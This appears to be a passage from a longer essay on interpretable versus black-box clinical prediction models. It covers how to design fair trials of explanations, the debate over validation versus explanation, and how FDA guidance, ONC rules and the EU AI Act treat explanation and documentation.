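A fair trial would give clinicians an interpretable model, an explained black box or a prediction without an explanation. The models would have to be equally accurate, because a doctor who follows a better model will make better decisions regardless of the explanation. Barnett's team could not have settled the question just by adding their black box to the experiment. Its average AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the interpretable model, and it was designed to use 10 seconds of each recording instead of 50.

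Equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison if the models make different mistakes. Suppose both are wrong about 20 patients in 100, but the interpretable model's mistakes are obvious and the black box's are subtle. Doctors will catch more of the interpretable model's mistakes even if they never look at its points. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing patients for whom both models predict the same risk, including some for whom both are wrong, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team chose flats on which their two models agreed. That would isolate the effect of what doctors see, but it would exclude every patient on whom only one model fails, so a second trial would have to test each model as it would run in the hospital.

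The screens should have the same layout, the same number of items and the same medical vocabulary. Vocabulary matters because a black box can also be explained in clinical terms. Ud Din and colleagues describe three small studies of prostate scans. In two of them, standard explanations such as heat maps did not help radiologists. In the third, explanations based on clinical concepts had positive results, even though the method measured how those concepts influenced an existing model. For the EEG model, a fair control would show the prediction beside an ordinary textbook example of the predicted pattern. If readers did equally well with that example, matching the recording to a similar one would have added nothing.

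When the layouts are identical, a doctor may see little difference between an interpretable model's points and a SHAP list. The difference should matter when she uses the list to change a prediction. In the earlier fever and confusion example, a doctor who learned that the patient was never confused might subtract SHAP's 20 points from model A's 45% and get 25%, but the model itself would predict 10%. An interpretable model with a term for the combination would let her reach the right figure. Hospital software could remove much of this advantage by rerunning the black box with the corrected information, so a trial should test that option too.

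Researchers had done little of this work on medical images by November 2025, according to a review by Ud Din and colleagues. Only four of the 51 studies it covered used explanations that the reviewers classed as built into the model, and they call direct comparisons of explanation types within one clinical setting rare. In the largest study of clinical concepts, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases, but those judgments don't show that they caught more errors. More worryingly, in a study with six clinicians, the explanations typical of interpretable image models (scores for named findings and comparisons with prototypes) raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Chanda's melanoma experiments also used a system based on named findings, but compared it with the same system's unexplained predictions,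 not with a black box with post-hoc explanations.

Detecting a difference in how many errors doctors catch would take a much larger trial than most of these. Suppose doctors accept 50% of wrong predictions from an explained black box and 40% from an interpretable model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong predictions in each group. If the models were wrong in one case in ten, each group would have to read about 3,900 cases, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. By comparison, Barnett's eight readers made 800 decisions with the AI.

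## Is thorough testing enough without an explanation, and what does the law ask for?

Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch a model's errors, and researchers have hardly tested whether interpretable models do better. Some people therefore want hospitals to spend less effort on understanding how a model works and more on proving that it helps patients. American and European lawmakers instead mostly ask for documentation, and in some cases for enough information for a doctor or patient to question the result.

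### The case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never needed to know why a treatment works before using it. Based on evidence that patients improved, they prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. London adds that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can still fail. Where knowledge of causes is this uncertain, he thinks checking that a method gives accurate results matters more than explaining how it does so.

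Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, object to explanations of single predictions. A heat map marks a region of the image, but the doctor has to decide what it means. They call this the *interpretability gap*, and they think people tend to fill it by assuming that the model relied on the same evidence they would have. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct route to safety and fairness, and they warn regulators against requiring explanations.

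Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They argue that a regulator who demands a post-hoc explanation gets a plausible story about a model that is still just as opaque. They would rather regulators examined safety and effectiveness, and required clinical trials for more of these products. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, disagree with such critics but accept their point that explaining an output doesn't justify it. They note that this is true of every kind of explanation. For example, an interpretable model that subtracts points for asthma fully explains its prediction, but the prediction is still a bad guide to which patients can go home.

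These arguments show that a doctor can be justified in using a model she doesn't understand, and that an explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right. But they don't show that testing is enough. London's comparison with drugs would support that conclusion only if models went through tests as demanding as drug trials, and most don't.

### What the tests would have to cover

The easiest way to test a model is on held-out patients from the developer's own hospital, but this gives little evidence of how well it will work at other hospitals. Few of the studies that Christodoulou's team reviewed tested models elsewhere. Such testing can expose a shortcut that exists only at the original hospital, such as a marker on its X-rays, but it may miss one that hospitals share. For example, doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that relies on seeing the drain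 could do well at every hospital and still miss new cases, which don't have a drain yet.

Testers also need results for separate groups of patients, but small groups are hard to test. Suppose a test includes 500 patients who deteriorated, 25 of them from one minority. If the model flagged 20 of those 25, its sensitivity for the group is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. The model may work well for these patients or miss more than a third of them. When the groups are large enough, comparing them can reveal problems that no explanation would. Pigot's team measured accuracy by group and found that all their transplant models ranked risk less accurately among Black recipients, which they could not have learned from reading the nomograms.

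The next step is to run the model on current patients without showing doctors the results. This reveals practical failures, such as laboratory values that arrive after the prediction is due. It can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. Researchers need a randomized trial to measure that, counting deaths, complications and unnecessary treatment. Doctors who have seen the model's warnings may start to treat all their patients differently, so researchers often have to randomize whole wards or hospitals, which requires many more patients.

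Testing has to continue after the hospital starts using the model, because patients and treatments change. But a useful model can look inaccurate during this monitoring. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of dying under ordinary care. Doctors see the warnings and treat these patients more intensively, and 15 die instead of 30. The model would then appear to predict twice the true risk. If the developer retrained it on the new records, the next version would rate such patients as fairly safe, much as the pneumonia models rated asthmatics. The hospital could avoid this by withholding warnings for some patients, but few doctors would agree to that once the warnings seemed to work.

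### Tests that the asthma model would pass

The pneumonia model with the asthma error would pass most of these tests. It would predict well at any other hospital that sent asthmatics to intensive care. Testing it separately on asthmatics wouldn't reveal the error, because few of them die under that care, just as the model predicts. Running it on current patients without showing doctors its predictions would also miss the error, because the harm begins only when doctors act on them.

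A randomized trial could detect this harm, but only if somebody looked in the right place. Suppose a very large trial has 20,000 patients in each group, of whom 1,000 have asthma. In this invented example, the model prevents a tenth of the deaths among other patients and doubles the deaths among asthmatics:

| Deaths | Usual care | Doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients (19,000 in each group) | 2,090 | 1,881 |
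| Asthmatics (1,000 in each group) | 80 | 160 |
| All patients | 2,170 | 2,041 |

The model saves 129 lives overall, so anyone who saw only the total would call the trial a success. Researchers who compared asthmatics separately would clearly see the 80 extra deaths among them. In a trial a tenth of the size, though, they would be comparing 16 deaths with 8, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If they checked a subgroup for each of the 46 features, they would also expect two or three false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. Someone who had read the model's terms would know to check asthmatics first.

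The asthma case therefore shows that tests on existing records are not enough, however many hospitals supply them. A randomized trial would reveal the error unless it was too small or nobody compared the right patients. But even in a successful trial, researchers find the error by counting deaths, whereas a developer who reads the model's asthma term can find it before the model affects any patient.

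This is an argument for inspecting models, and it doesn't automatically favour interpretable ones. A developer could also look for the asthma effect in a black box by plotting SHAP values for thousands of patients, but she would then depend on the plot reflecting the model accurately, which she wouldn't with an additive model. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and evidence a false dichotomy. This seems right for developers, who can inspect a model and then run a trial.

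### Models and drugs

Cinà and colleagues also object to the comparison with drugs. They think a prediction model is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because it can fail in ways that the operator has to recognize and control. But this comparison doesn't show that doctors need an explanation of each prediction. A radiographer needs to know how her machine can fail, but she doesn't need an explanation of each picture. Training and good documentation might give a doctor the equivalent knowledge of a black box.

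Cinà and colleagues' criticism of clinical trials is more damaging to the case for testing. Trials often include unrepresentative patients, go out of date quickly, and take a lot of time and money. Most new drugs fail in them. They conclude that nobody should start large numbers of trials on tools whose workings are entirely unknown. That is a good reason to screen models before a trial, but not to accept an explanation in place of one, since an explanation provides no evidence about whether patients do better.

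Models are also less stable than drugs. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model may become unreliable when the incoming data change, as Cinà and colleagues note. A vendor can also retrain the model, leaving the hospital with a version that was not tested in the original trial. London's argument holds for a model that stays the same and is used under conditions like those of its trial. If either changes, the hospital has to test it again.

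How much explanation a tool needs may depend on its task. Cinà and colleagues think software that speeds up image reconstruction might need no explanation, while a model that predicts complications might need one if the doctor has to discuss the risks with the patient.

### Reasons that doctors and patients can dispute

Suppose a well-tested model gives a woman an 8% risk of dying, but her doctor thinks she looks much sicker than that. The tests show that about 8 in 100 patients with this prediction die, but not whether this woman is an exception. Hatherley and colleagues call this the *reconciliation problem*, meaning that a doctor who can't follow how the model reached its prediction has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

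A model's documentation can settle some disagreements between its prediction and the doctor's judgment. If the doctor is worried because her patient has suddenly become confused, and confusion isn't among the listed inputs, the doctor has a good reason to set the prediction aside. If confusion is an input, the doctor needs to know how much it affected the prediction. An interpretable model can show this, while a post-hoc explanation may give a wrong figure. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that information about a model's reliability can justify accepting or overriding its advice, even without an explanation of how it works.

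A patient can challenge a wrong blood pressure reading if the hospital shows her the data that went into the model. But she may also object to how the model uses correct data, and accuracy tests can't settle that objection. Suppose the model gives her a lower priority for treatment because of her type of insurance. Insurance might really predict the outcome, so the model could pass every accuracy test and her objection could still be fair.

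The argument from contestability holds here, but only for explanations that are true. Hatherley and colleagues concede the difficulty with an example of a manager who cites lack of money when he rejects a proposal, but is really worried about his own position. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change his decision. Similarly, if a patient's priority is explained by her blood pressure but was actually based on her insurance, she could have her blood pressure corrected and still get the same priority.

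### The defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues still think post-hoc explanations are worth having. They argue that doctors rely on explanations from colleagues even though people's stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement, and they see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that researchers' frequent misuse of *p*-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, calls for better training rather than abandoning significance tests.

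The comparison with colleagues leaves out the follow-up questions that make their explanations useful. A doctor can ask a colleague what else she considered, whether she examined the patient herself, and how sure she is, but can't get those answers from a SHAP chart. The comparison would be stronger if clinicians had a similar way to check the software's explanation.

They make a better argument about what they call *functional understanding*. Scientists learn from simplified models that are false, and a doctor might likewise learn from an imperfect explanation how the black box's output changes when the patient's data change. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict such changes. Whether an explanation helps depends on which change the doctor is considering. As the fever and confusion example showed, a SHAP list can mislead her when features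 matter mainly in combination.

Hatherley and colleagues also rely on the lung-lesion experiment, in which explanations helped radiologists with a task they could check by eye. The experiment doesn't show that explanations help in general, and they don't claim that it does. Jabbour's trial is a reason to doubt a general benefit. They reject the idea of a single solution to the black-box problem and want to combine post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias, and how they involved its intended users.

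Explanations may also help with monitoring. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a clinician who sees an odd reason for one patient's prediction can report it, and developers can then check whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere. This requires only some explanations to reveal a problem, which is less demanding than protecting each patient from a wrong prediction. The hospital would still have to collect these reports, and the developer would have to follow them up.

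### Rudin's two proposals

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin proposes a legal ban on deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

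The stricter rule would give a clear answer in some of the comparisons already described. In the heart-transplant study, an interpretable model did as well as the best black box, so a hospital would have to use an interpretable one. In the fall-risk study, XGBoost was more accurate than the readable score, so the rule would allow the black box unless somebody found a better interpretable model. In the mammography comparison, it would be unclear whether the rule applied, because the test was too small to tell the models apart.

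A regulator would have to decide how small a gap in performance counts as equal and who has to prove it. A developer can't prove that no equally good interpretable model exists, since someone might find one later. If outsiders had to produce one, they would need the patients' data, which vendors and hospitals rarely share.

A reporting duty avoids both problems, but a vendor could meet it by fitting a crude decision tree and reporting that interpretable models perform badly. To prevent this, the regulator could name the methods that developers must try, or have an independent team fit the interpretable models. The hospital could then see the performance gap and work out how many patients it affects.

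Both proposals are based on the assumption that an interpretable model is better when accuracy is equal. Experiments with clinicians have given this little support so far, but the history of the pneumonia models shows that interpretability helps developers. At equal accuracy, even a small advantage would justify choosing the interpretable model, because the only drawbacks are the extra development work and the loss of the vendor's secrecy. Neither proposal replaces testing, since two models can be equally accurate on the same distorted records and both be wrong about asthmatics.

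### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Congress has exempted by law some software that supports doctors' decisions, and the FDA explains the exemption in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the one from 6 January.

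Software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. It must also let her "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

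If a black box fails the last condition, independent review, it legally counts as a device, and the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA then supervises the software more closely, but failing the condition doesn't make it illegal or bar hospitals from using it.

To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind the method and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is secret. The FDA also warns developers against overloading the reader, and says that some may need to test whether users can understand the information presented.

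One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses the written mammogram report and other records to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The program still fails because the developers don't adequately disclose the inputs, show whether the development and validation data were independent, or tell the doctor which key variables influenced the recommendation. So the FDA wants both evidence of testing and some explanation of the individual result.

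The condition that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation doesn't require an interpretable model. The FDA's guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable methods, and a black box with a list of its most important features could qualify. The FDA doesn't require developers to measure whether the list is faithful to the model, so a plausible but wrong one might pass. The condition also assumes that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will use her own judgement, and the experiments on wrong advice give reason to doubt this.

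The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and that a doctor would have no time to review the basis for the software's output. Software that estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event at some future time may be exempt, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is a device, as is a sepsis alarm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A pneumonia model in an emergency department could well be a device even if the doctor can read every point, and all models that analyze X-rays or EEGs are devices, however interpretable they are.

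### Information in American health records

Many hospitals run risk models inside their electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out a regulation requiring certified software to support "source attributes", which are facts about each decision-support tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must provide these facts for the predictive models they supply with that software. ONC calls the requirement an "AI model card". When ONC adopted the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that the information would include a tool's proper use, its known risks, and how the developer maintains it. Only a limited set of identified users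 had to have access, so the rule didn't guarantee that a doctor would see any of this information beside a prediction. The rule required documentation, but not an interpretable model or an explanation of each result.

ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

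ONC's criticism is fair if the documentation was meant to help doctors at the bedside. But a hospital choosing a model can also use the documentation to find out how the developer tested the model and for which patients. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws may still impose duties on them.

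### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical model can fall into this class in two ways. Annex I lists product laws, which in the 2024 text included the law on medical devices, and an AI device covered by these laws is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which in healthcare include prioritizing emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and pricing health insurance.

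Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They have to include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". A developer could therefore supply a black box and still comply by providing good documentation and some guidance on reading the results.

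Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid, but it doesn't require any particular kind of tool or an interpretable model.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also let the Commission limit duties under the Act where certain product laws already give equal protection,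 so the requirements for some products could change again before they start. Finally, they replaced organizations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI with a weaker duty to take measures to support their learning.

Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The hospital or other organization that used the system must provide them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A recital, which guides interpretation, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*), so a hospital might argue that the right doesn't apply when a doctor made up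 her own mind.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom software placed at the back of an emergency queue could ask for one, but a woman whose mammogram a black-box model misread generally could not, because reading mammograms isn't one of those uses. The article requires an explanation of the decision and doesn't mention the model's calculations. A hospital might satisfy it by stating that the software rated the patient as low-risk and that the nurse relied on this rating and a normal pulse.

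The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Under the original timetable, it applied from 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III now begin in December 2027, so patients may not be able to rely on it before then.

None of these American or European rules requires an interpretable model, and none contains either of Rudin's proposals:

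| Rule | Explanation | Documentation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Basis of each recommendation, if the software is to escape device regulation | Yes, on the same condition | Current version from 29 January 2026 |
| ONC source attributes | No | Yes | Abolished from 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information to interpret the output, where applicable | Yes | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
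| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff must be able to interpret the output | No separate requirement | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No | Originally 2 August 2026, now unclear in practice |
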